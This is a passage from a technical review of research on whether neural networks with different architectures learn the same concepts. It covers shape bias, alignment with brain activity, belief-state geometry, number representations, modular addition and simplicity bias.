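| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent convolutional network) | 95 | 65 | 93 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional network) | 87 | 24 | 89 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| Vision transformer trained on images with captions (CLIP) | 96 | 76 | 95 |

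Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well on the 6-by-6 grid. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28% of its accuracy, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, meaning the parts of an object. The same architecture with a modern training recipe did nearly as well as the vision transformer, so most of the gap between the first ResNet-50 and the transformer comes from training. Some of the gain may arise because modern recipes sometimes blank out patches of the training images, which is somewhat similar to the shuffling test. EfficientNet's result shows that architecture or network size may still have some effect.

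Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the repainted images. When 88 volunteers tried to name the textures, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Convolutional networks that could choose from all their labels named the right shape in only 4% of the images. Shape bias doesn't reflect this low accuracy because it is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

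Kim and colleagues made new images that isolate a shape or a texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means relying only on texture, ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones.

These newer tests only partly replace the old one, because they measure how well a network does when it has one cue or lacks one, while the repainted images show which cue it follows when the two conflict. A network could recognise a cat with smoothed fur and still call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. The 2018 result holds for those images, but it is weak evidence that convolution itself gives a network texture concepts.

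Networks trained on more images seem to prefer shape more strongly, though few comparisons change only the size of the training set. In the table, the transformer trained with captions nearly matches people on every test. Kim and colleagues also tested transformers trained on two billion captioned images and on 142 million images without captions, and both groups preferred shape on the new images. Compared with networks trained on ImageNet, these networks had different training objectives as well as more data.

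The cues a network uses also depend on the subject of its images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and medical pictures and found that the satellite networks depended heavily on texture, while the medical ones depended more on colour. A field of crops has no typical outline, so texture is a sensible way to recognize it. With the architecture fixed, the networks relied on the cues that were informative in each domain, as the hypothesis would predict.

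### Matching the brain

Researchers can also compare architectures by how well each one predicts activity in a brain looking at the same pictures, as Conwell and colleagues did in 2024. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), they found that vastly different architectures can match the brain about equally well, and that the variety of the training images, or "visual diet", had the most consistent influence.

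Two networks could match brain activity about equally well overall without having the same concepts, since each could match a different part of that activity. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined individual dimensions of activity in 19 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. They split the activity of layers throughout each network into uncorrelated dimensions, ordered by how much each varies from image to image, for a total of 149,743.

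They then scored the universality of each dimension as follows.

1. Choose one of the other networks and fit a weighted sum of its activity that predicts the dimension.
2. Measure the correlation between the prediction and the actual values on images left out of the fit.
3. Repeat this with every other network and take the median correlation.

A dimension that every network contains scores close to 1, and one found in only a single network scores close to 0. Chen and Bonner scored similarity to the brain in the same way, but replaced the other networks with brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs.

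Most dimensions scored near 0 on both measures, but a small group scored high on both, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.65. Very few dimensions were shared with the brain but specific to a few networks. We would expect many of these if the brain resembled one family of architectures much more than the others.

Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its ten most universal dimensions, and then to five, and compared its arrangement of the photographs with the brain's. The match did not get worse and on average improved slightly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison, like CKA, mostly reflects the dimensions that vary most, and universal dimensions tend to vary a lot. But variance alone doesn't explain the link between universality and similarity to the brain, since a correlation of 0.40 remained after Chen and Bonner controlled for the order of the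 dimensions.

Differences in architecture don't necessarily explain the many unshared dimensions, because Chen and Bonner found the same pattern in 20 copies of one convolutional network that differed only in their random starting weights. These dimensions may be leftovers from the starting weights that training never changed, or they may be solutions that only one network happened to find.

Some evidence suggests that the shared dimensions correspond to recognizable concepts. In nine copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions near the output grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports. Similarity between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with similarity between their captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal dimensions. This shows that such concepts survive a change of task, but all nine networks had the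 same architecture, and Chen and Bonner did not repeat the caption test on the networks with different architectures.

Universality is relative to the networks compared. If a group of networks were all trained to count red pixels, that count would be universal within the group. The 19 networks all learned from the same photographs, which may account for part of what they share. In a preliminary analysis of networks trained on different image collections, including faces and places, Chen and Bonner still found shared dimensions, and these were again the most similar to the brain's.

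### Squares, parallelograms and stick figures

*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) compares recent convolutional networks and transformers more directly. The first task used data from 330 people who had to find the odd one out among nine four-sided shapes. The researchers treated two shapes as more dissimilar the faster and more accurately people could tell them apart, then checked whether each network also placed dissimilar shapes far apart.

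The best networks reached a correlation of almost 0.9 with people. A simple model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides reached 0.68, and every network trained on the smaller, 1,000-class version of ImageNet did worse. Pajot and colleagues predicted each network's score from its training-set size, architecture, training method and number of weights, then scrambled one factor at a time. Scrambling training-set size reduced the share of variation explained (R²) by 0.84. Scrambling architecture reduced it by 0.23, with transformers tending to score higher, and scrambling the other two factors made little difference.

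The advantage of transformers disappeared when Pajot and colleagues excluded all convolutional networks except the ConvNeXt family. Older convolutional networks gain less from very large training sets, so they had lowered the average for convolution. The same restriction removed the advantage in a second task, in which people memorized one of 68 abstract figures and then picked it out from among six.

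This is good evidence against a general difference between convolution and attention, with two reservations. First, a test on fewer networks can miss a real difference. Second, ConvNeXt's designers set out to make a convolutional network that scales like a transformer. If engineers select designs for how well they learn from huge datasets, recent architectures may have ended up with similar inductive biases. The result would then be better evidence about the architectures people currently build than about every architecture that could work.

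In a third task, the networks had to match photographs with minimal drawings, such as a fish made from an ellipse and a triangle. People find the right drawing immediately. The best network gave it an average rank of 2.2 out of 24, and training method mattered most in this task. Training method and dataset size tend to go together among these networks, so how much each contributed is uncertain in all three tasks. A collection of two billion images probably includes many diagrams, which would help networks of any architecture with geometry.

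### Where architecture still shows

In *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on microscope pictures of gastruloids, which are clusters of human stem cells that imitate an early embryo, and on pictures of simulated tumours. Each network had to compress an image into 16 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the image and tell when it was taken. All the networks had about 2.75 million weights.

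The most informative comparison is between a convolutional network and a Fourier neural operator. The Fourier network breaks an image into waves of different lengths and processes those, so each of its layers covers the whole image and tends to pick up broad, smooth patterns. Evarts and colleagues used the compressed numbers to tell gastruloids with normal chromosomes from those with abnormal ones. The convolutional network scored 0.62 and the Fourier network 0.67, where 1 is perfect. On the tumours, the scores were 0.62 and 0.63.

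The two networks seemed to reach their results in different ways. Heat maps of the regions that most affected the reconstruction showed many small spots for the convolutional network and broad areas for the Fourier network. When Evarts and colleagues changed the most useful compressed values and reconstructed the image, the convolutional network's picture tended to change in intricate patches, while the Fourier network's tended to change in rings around the centre.

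This sort of result is hard to reconcile with the natural abstractions hypothesis, since the networks were about equally accurate but used features of different sizes. However, the evidence for the difference is visual. Evarts and colleagues didn't test whether one network's features could be computed from the other's, and they warn that the Fourier network's recurring attention to one corner of the image may be an artefact. The classification scores are also modest for a choice between two classes, so perhaps neither network found the features that best separate them.

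*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference in world models that use pretrained components. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Each one in the paper combined a frozen image network, which turned a picture into a list of features, with a transformer that learned to predict the next list. The frozen networks were three kinds of vision transformer (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and a small convolutional network, ResNet-18. The environments were five simulated control tasks, such as moving through a maze and pushing an object.

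Li and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between the predictors. Their reference was the best planner, which used DINOv2. Over ten passes through the training data, the SigLIP and MAE models generally moved closer to the reference, while the ResNet-18 model stayed far away in all five environments. The pattern held after about 50 passes, and when they used a SigLIP or MAE model as the reference. They conclude that architecture strongly constrains what the models learn.

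The experiment can't establish that, because the frozen networks differ in size and training objective as well as architecture, and the part that learned to predict was always a transformer. The ResNet-18 model also planned poorly in an environment where an agent has to get past a wall, succeeding 30% of the time compared with 90% for the reference model. Part of its distance from the others may therefore only mean that it learned the environment less well. But poor planning isn't the whole explanation, because in the maze the ResNet-18 model succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the larger DINOv2 models, which were much closer to the reference.

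Architecture also doesn't explain some differences among the transformers. Li and colleagues stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. In the wall environment, SigLIP layers followed by DINOv2 layers succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 2% for MAE layers followed by DINOv2 layers, although both models used vision transformers. The MAE network had learned to fill in missing parts of images, and its representations may have left out something that planning requires.

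### Data, pretraining and measurement

The biological networks learned from about 5,500 gastruloid images or 9,000 tumour images, compared with more than a million in the ImageNet studies and two billion for the largest networks that Pajot and colleagues tested. With so few images, a network's inductive bias has more influence on what it learns. Evarts and colleagues think the lack of data also explains why their vision transformer did worst at classifying gastruloids and tumours, since transformers usually need large datasets or pretraining.

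Pretraining can reduce architecture's influence, because a network that has seen a vast range of images brings general features to a new task. But if the pretrained part is frozen, as in the world models, later training can't correct what that part leaves out. Training a convolutional network of similar size to DINOv2 on the same images, with the same objective, would show how much of the ResNet-18 result is due to architecture.

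The choice of measure also affects the results. Chen and Bonner's method counts a dimension as shared if a weighted sum of another network's activity, taken from any layers, can reproduce it. It also discards where in the image each feature occurs, and convolution and attention might differ in how they represent location. Neighbour overlap depends on everything in a layer, so two networks can have the same ten dimensions and still score low because their other dimensions differ. Some of the apparent conflict between the brain study and the world-model study could disappear if researchers applied both measures to the same networks.

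## Do sequence models with different architectures learn the same concepts?

Sequence models with different architectures usually hold the same information, but they can store it in such different forms that a simple test finds a concept in one network and misses it in another. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, four architectures trained on artificial strings all developed the same geometric representation of the process that generated the strings. In another, language models trained on the same web pages all represented numbers with the same periods, but researchers could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM's representation until they changed its architecture.

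### Guessing a hidden state

A hidden Markov process produces a string of symbols from a state the observer never sees. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, use one called Mess3, which has three hidden states and the symbols *a*, *b* and *c*. At each step, the state stays the same with 90% probability or switches to each of the other two with 5% probability. The process then emits a symbol. State 1 emits *a* 85% of the time, and *b* and *c* 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours *b* in the same way, and state 3 favours *c*.

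An observer who knows these rules can work out the probability of each of the three hidden states, and these probabilities make up the observer's belief state. They start at a third each. After one a, they are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second a raises the probability of state 1 to 97%, while a b after the first a changes the probabilities to 36%, 59% and 5%.

The belief state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. If two strings lead to the same belief state, a perfect predictor doesn't need to store which one occurred.

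Since the three probabilities add up to 100%, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new symbol moves the point by one of three fixed rules, and the points the process can reach form a fractal. Nearby points give similar predictions about the whole future.

### One geometry in four architectures

Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a plain recurrent network to predict the next symbol. Each had four layers of 64 units and read strings of eight symbols. The networks never received the hidden states or the rules.

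After training, the researchers ran every possible string of up to eight symbols through each network and joined the activity of its four layers into one list of 256 numbers. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from these lists to the correct belief states. The fit was good for all four architectures, so each network's activity contains the triangle and its fractal, up to a shift and a stretch.

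A map with 256 inputs is flexible enough that it might have fitted well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure on networks with random, untrained weights. These fitted poorly, so the geometry comes from training and not from having many units.

A second process, the Bloch Walk, is a harder case. It emits the symbols 0 to 3, and no classical model with finitely many hidden states generates it exactly, but a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, is enough. A qubit has a continuum of states of certainty, compared with two for an ordinary bit, so the belief states for this process lie in a disc whose whole rim represents certainty. If the belief state starts at the centre, observing a 0 moves it 27% of the way to the rim, which raises the chance of another 0 from 25% to about 27%.

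All four architectures also learned the disc, though none of them is quantum. Two continuous numbers are enough to track a point in a disc, and a network's activations are continuous apart from rounding. Riechers and colleagues also tried a classical approximation with 64 states that remembers only the last three symbols. For the transformer and the LSTM, they compared the angles between belief states with the angles between the points recovered from the network. R² (where 1 is a perfect match) was at least 0.99 for the disc and between 0.42 and 0.56 for the classical approximation.

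Four networks with different architectures all contained the minimal belief geometry, which supports the natural abstractions hypothesis. Many different models could generate the same strings, but this geometry depends only on the strings.

### What the fitted map leaves open

The result is weaker than it looks, because in Mess3 the belief state is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear test can therefore distinguish a network that represents belief states from one that represents only next-symbol probabilities. The Bloch Walk has the same problem, because the difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1 gives one coordinate of the point in the disc, and the difference between those of 2 and 3 gives the other. Any network that predicts well must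 compute these probabilities, so finding the disc may show little more than that it predicts well.

Riechers and colleagues also used a process, FRDN, that avoids this problem. It has only two symbols, so the next-symbol probabilities amount to one number, while the belief state needs three. All four architectures fitted the belief-state geometry here too. But every "a" resets the process, so strings of up to eight symbols lead to at most 16 different belief states. A network that only counted the "b"s since the last "a" could produce a good fit.

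The result is more surprising for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network has to carry the belief state in its memory, but a transformer can look back at the whole string, so at any one position it needs only enough information to predict the next symbol. A transformer that holds the full belief state therefore holds more than it needs for the task.

The processes are tiny, and the researchers knew the right answer before they fitted the map, whereas nobody has a formula for the hidden state behind a newspaper article. Balcells and colleagues removed one of these limits. They gave six open language models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters strings of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes, and the models had to work out each process from the prompt alone. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and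 process.

For two of the four families of processes, the models' activations predicted the belief state more accurately than the true next-symbol probabilities did, which answers the objection about Mess3. When the researchers overwrote the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief state, the models' predictions shifted to fit it. But the researchers did not set out to compare architectures, and they warn that linear regression can find apparent structure that the network does not encode, especially when the target has few dimensions. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) adds that a toy language determined entirely by a hidden process is poor evidence about natural language.

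### Same information, different layout

A good fit for four architectures shows that each network contains the geometry somewhere, but not what the rest of the activity is like or how the network separates the geometry from it. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines this with random walks on a grid. A walker takes 20 steps and must finish at a fixed point, and the network predicts each next step from up to eight earlier ones. A perfect predictor needs only the walker's position and the time.

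Small transformers and 60 recurrent networks (LSTMs and GRUs) all reached the best possible accuracy, and linear maps could recover the walker's position and the time from both kinds. In the transformers, the first attention layer produced position and time almost in isolation. It averaged all earlier steps with equal weight, so for a walker who had gone right, right, up and left, the average step was a quarter to the right and a quarter up. This average and a code for the time accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in the activity at that stage. In the recurrent networks, the same quantities were mixed with much other variation.

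In one version of the task, obstacles made the next step equally likely to be up or down at three different positions, although the walker's later options differed. The transformers still represented the three positions differently, so they encoded more information than they needed to predict the next step, probably because attention can compute averages easily.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a similar difference of degree. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single symbols, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes ten. Transformers ended up using about 11. When added noise made separate tracking less accurate, the transformers still went through a stage with about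 ten dimensions before using more.

Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs also represented all five processes, and their activity looked more like separate tracking than joint tracking. But as these networks became wider, their activity became less concentrated in a few dimensions, and this happened at smaller widths in LSTMs. The architectures therefore seem to share a tendency to divide the world into parts, though they differ in how cleanly they do it.

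### Numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several models, most with about 300 million parameters, that they had trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, and here each whole number from 0 to 999 was one token. Every token has an embedding, a learned list of 1,024 numbers that is the model's first representation of it.

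Fu and colleagues took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in order and measured how strongly they repeat at each period. All the models had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. So did older word vectors and even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text. Presumably people write round numbers more often than others. Fu and colleagues call this agreement spectral convergence.

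They then tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the embeddings, could identify a number's last digit. The scores below run from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), and a score of 85 means the probe was right about 87% of the time. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, procedures that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights.

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
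| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent, with a linear memory update) | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent, with a linear memory update) | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM | – | about 0 |

Fu and colleagues call a high score geometric convergence, because it means that numbers with the same last digit occupy their own region. The LSTM showed no geometric convergence, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four made no difference. But adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the score to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling even numbers from odd.

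The two newer recurrent networks did nearly as well as the transformer, so recurrence itself is not the obstacle. The LSTM also had no normalization and only about half as many weights outside its embeddings as the others. Residual connections plausibly have their effect by giving the training signal a more direct route back to the embeddings. The ranking also depended on the optimizer, with the transformer ahead of Mamba-2 under Muon and behind it under AdamW.

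The gap between architectures in current use seems to close in larger models. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including two of the Mamba type, probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98. Scores for remainders after division by 3 varied much more, but not by architecture, as one Mamba-type model scored 99 and the other 49.

### Why a peak is not enough

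A peak at period 10 measures how far apart the average embeddings of the ten last digits are. If the averages are identical, there is no peak, and a probe that relies on differences between averages cannot tell the digits apart. Fu and colleagues claim this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose each embedding is a single value, with −1, −1 and 2 for three even numbers and 0 for three odd ones. Both averages are 0, so there is no peak at period 2, but a cut at −0.5 still sorts five of the six numbers correctly. In practice, a model without the peak is unlikely to have well-separated groups.

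The peak is not sufficient because the averages can be far apart while the individual numbers scatter much further. For example, a version of the researchers' construction gives each number a single value, its last digit plus 100 times the number formed by its other digits, so 37 becomes 307, 38 becomes 308 and 47 becomes 407. A linear probe can divide the line of values into at most ten stretches, one for each digit. The numbers ending in 7 are spread along the whole line with other numbers between them, so no such division gets more than 10.9% right.

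If the other digits are multiplied by 0.001 instead of 100, all the numbers ending in 7 fall between 7 and 7.1, and the probe is perfect. The peak at period 10 is the same size in both cases, because changing the multiplier shifts all ten averages equally.

The LSTM's embeddings resembled the scattered version, and they scored about a hundred times worse than the transformer's on a measure of how well the groups separate along the best direction. Methods that look for visible structure can mislead, since the raw frequency counts also have the peaks but contain no learned concept.

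A lookup table could still recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings, because each number has its own embedding. The probe tests whether the model groups numbers with the same last digit together, a question that the theorems about natural latents leave open.

### What the text teaches

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer and the optimizer (Muon) fixed and damaged the training data in several ways. The table gives the score for the last digit.

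| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72 |
| Context cut to two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 remained after all these changes, even the last, which leaves only the frequencies. The usable grouping also depended on the words around a number, other numbers nearby and long contexts. The score fell gradually as these disappeared, and no single cue accounts for the grouping.

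The grouping also seems to be useful. When both models were trained further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the original learned faster than the one with random numbers. The two models differ in more than their number embeddings, so this doesn't prove that the grouping caused the advantage.

### Adding nine digits and adding three

The web-text experiments change the data or the architecture. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition and found that how text is split into tokens can matter as much.

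With numbers of up to nine digits, the model reads and writes in blocks of three digits. To add 457,812 and 286,345, it has to produce 744 and 157, where the 157 comes from 812 + 345 = 1,157 with the 1 carried over. Each block of the answer is therefore a sum that wraps around to 0 after 999. This pushes the model to represent remainders, and with either optimizer the probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

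With sums up to 999, every number is a single token and the sums never wrap around. The model could place the numbers on a circle of 1,000, on a circle of 1,111 or in some other arrangement and give the same answers. There were only about 500,000 different pairs to learn from. With Muon, the peaks appeared at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model learned to add unseen pairs from only one of two random starts.

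The numeral system also mattered. On six-digit addition in base 15, the probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 they performed at chance, even at telling even numbers from odd. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of two numbers with no common factor (2 and 5, 3 and 5), which gives the model smaller problems to solve separately.

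This limits what we can learn about the natural abstractions hypothesis from number representations. A number's last digit depends on how people write numbers, so it would be odd to expect every mind to represent it. Evenness does not depend on notation, but in these experiments notation determined whether it was easy to read from the model's representations. The addition experiments used only transformers, so they show how the task and the tokens can shape a model's representations, but not whether other architectures would respond in the same way.

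### What the data fix and what the architecture fixes

The data determine what information a network needs to predict accurately. Every trained architecture represented belief states and the walker's position, because a network without them would predict worse, at least over the following steps. The data also determine shallow regularities such as the periodic peaks, which follow from frequencies alone.

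The architecture has more influence on the form a concept takes. It affects whether a quantity has its own stage of computation, how many dimensions the network spreads it over and whether a linear probe can read it at a given layer. Architecture seems to matter most when a concept helps only a little. Getting the last digit of a number right hardly changes how well a model predicts web pages, whereas a wrong belief state reduces accuracy at every symbol. That would explain why the two main experiments support different answers, but nobody has tested this by varying how useful one concept is and comparing architectures.

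On Wentworth's reading, the hypothesis is about internal structures as well as information, so the LSTM's scattered numbers count against it. They are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be, because one standard component removed much of the difference and nearly all current architectures include it.

Comparisons on ordinary text also suggest that current architectures differ more in how they arrange features than in which features they learn. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features with only a few active at once, on Mamba, a state space model, and Pythia, a transformer. Over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, it found matches for 99.98% of the features in the middle layers. That figure depends on how close a match has to be, and matching features one by one does not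 show that the networks relate them in the same way. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that the two kinds of model agree on which inputs lie close together but arrange the full set of inputs differently.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from inputs like those in training. Riechers and colleagues expect that the way each architecture updates its beliefs will affect how it handles unfamiliar inputs, as it did for the networks that learned parity.

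## When the data leave a concept open, what decides?

The learner's inductive bias decides, but the broad type of architecture often isn't what matters. In some experiments every architecture makes the same choice, and in others a small change within one architecture reverses it.

### Three ways to leave a concept open

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because wherever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that would not help, because the word the linguist translates as "same" might mean "part of the same rabbit as". The answers would then fit "undetached rabbit parts" as well as "rabbit". Quine concluded that nothing people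 say or do could settle the question.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved something similar for machine learning in 2019. Suppose independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate a set of images. Their theorem shows that infinitely many other sets of independent factors, each mixing the originals, would generate the same images with the same frequencies. For example, let size s and brightness b be independent and each follow the standard bell curve. Then (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A program that draws images from s and b can draw the same images from the two mixtures by first recovering s and b. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to favour size and brightness, however many images it studies.

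The theorem assumes that the learner has only single images. If each object appears in two photographs taken in different light, size is what the two share. Size is then a natural latent, like the shared bit in the two-bit example. Extra structure in the data can therefore partly replace an inductive bias.

Quine's rabbit and the mixed factors are cases of free internals, in which the data determine what a system does but not the variables it uses to do it. In free extrapolation, the data determine what a system does only on familiar inputs, as with the networks that learned parity. With tied features, two features predict the label equally well, like a cow and the meadow behind it. Tied features also leave open what a system does on unfamiliar inputs, such as a cow on a beach, but they are easier to study because an experimenter can choose both features in advance.

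### Same outputs, different insides

The fact that a network's outputs can leave its hidden activity undetermined is simplest to see in a two-layer linear network. Its output is y = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights, and h = W₁x is the hidden activity. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But the hidden activity becomes Qh, which can be a stretched or sheared version of h.

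Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way such a network can reach the lowest possible error. They proved that the hidden layer can arrange the inputs almost arbitrarily. In a task about items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that placed the items in the shape of an elephant without losing accuracy.

Performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs depend only on the product W₂W₁, so requiring them does not remove this freedom. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes most of it. Suppose a network has two weights and must multiply its input by 1, so that w₁w₂ = 1. If each weight has random errors with a small variance σ², the variance of the product is about σ²(w₁² + w₂²). That is 2σ² when both weights are 1, but about 100σ² when they are 10 and 0.1. In the general case, the similarity between any two inputs in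 the hidden layer is the same in all the solutions least sensitive to noise in the weights, so these solutions differ only by rotations and reflections.

Minimizing the total size of the weights also fixes the similarities, but usually at different values. Two networks that compute the same function under different pressures can therefore get a low similarity score. Braun and colleagues also found that one network's hidden activity could predict another's well even when the two computed different functions.

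The proof concerns what is possible, not what training usually produces. When a ReLU network learned to recognize handwritten digits from small initial weights, its hidden layer did reflect the task. The researchers needed a special optimization procedure to make the layer's activity on 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants while keeping the network's answers on the training set unchanged. Still, accurate prediction alone can't explain why trained networks agree internally when they do. A preference for small weights is a plausible explanation, and it can act on both transformers and convolutional networks.

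### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition illustrates what trained networks do when the data leave their internal workings open. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 as the divisor. Many of the networks represented each number as an angle on a circle.

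Nanda and colleagues had earlier found a transformer that added the two angles, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock solution. This method requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and attention can multiply.

The pizza solution averages the two points instead, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 0 and 1, 5 and 8, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This requires no multiplication, only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily.

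The pizza solution fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks made up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers reduced one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33%. With three circles it was 91%.

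Zhong and colleagues then varied how far each network used learned attention instead of giving every position equal weight. Networks tended to learn the clock algorithm when attention was strong and the pizza algorithm when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the clock. All the networks compared got every held-out sum right. A modest change in architecture therefore seemed to change the internal variables without changing the behaviour.

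Two later papers dispute this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both solutions use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. For example, a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must leave 10 when divided by 91. In the trained networks, each unit responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and a few such groups are enough to identify the answer.

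Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, report that the clock does not arise in practice. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with learned attention and those with equal attention formed nearly identical discs of midpoints. The networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the clock and the pizza both contained this disc.

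One design, which placed the codes for the two numbers side by side instead of adding them, formed a different shape in its first layer: a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc, but no map can reverse this, because the disc does not record which number came first. In later layers, all the designs moved towards a circle of answers. To explain the circular arrangement of numbers, *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network will place numbers along a closed curve if it has learned that their order and grouping don't matter.

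So the task seems to fix the final variable, while the architecture affects the steps leading to it. This difference is smaller than the one Zhong and colleagues described, but the conclusion may not cover every solution. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' theorem assumes that each unit's activity is a wave in each of the two numbers. In the 2023 study, only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in a circle. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve.

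### One cut or four

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with 50 input values, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One value needed a single cut to separate the two classes. The other 49 each needed four cuts, because the classes alternated in five bands. The number of cuts gives a precise measure of simplicity.

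To find out which values a trained network used, the researchers replaced some of them with values from other, randomly chosen examples. Scrambling all 49 complex values did not affect how well the network separated the classes, but scrambling the simple one reduced its performance to chance. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When the researchers removed the simple value, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had been able to learn them.

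The same happened with images. Each picture in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four image networks, all convolutional, relied entirely on the digit.

Different architectures settled on the same feature, so this shared bias favours convergence, though not necessarily on the feature people would choose. The test gave architectures little chance to differ, however, because randomly rotating the artificial data removed any local patterns or order that convolution or recurrence could have used. In the parity experiments, by contrast, the order of the bits gave the recurrent network an advantage.

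Later work suggests that networks need not neglect complex features. The learned activation function described earlier shifted a network's reliance from the digit towards the photograph, at least for a while. The networks that Lampinen and colleagues discuss also learned parity alongside an easier feature, because they had to report both. A network ignores the complex feature when it can predict the label without it.

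### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied free extrapolation with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million solar systems, each a sequence of planet positions over time. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

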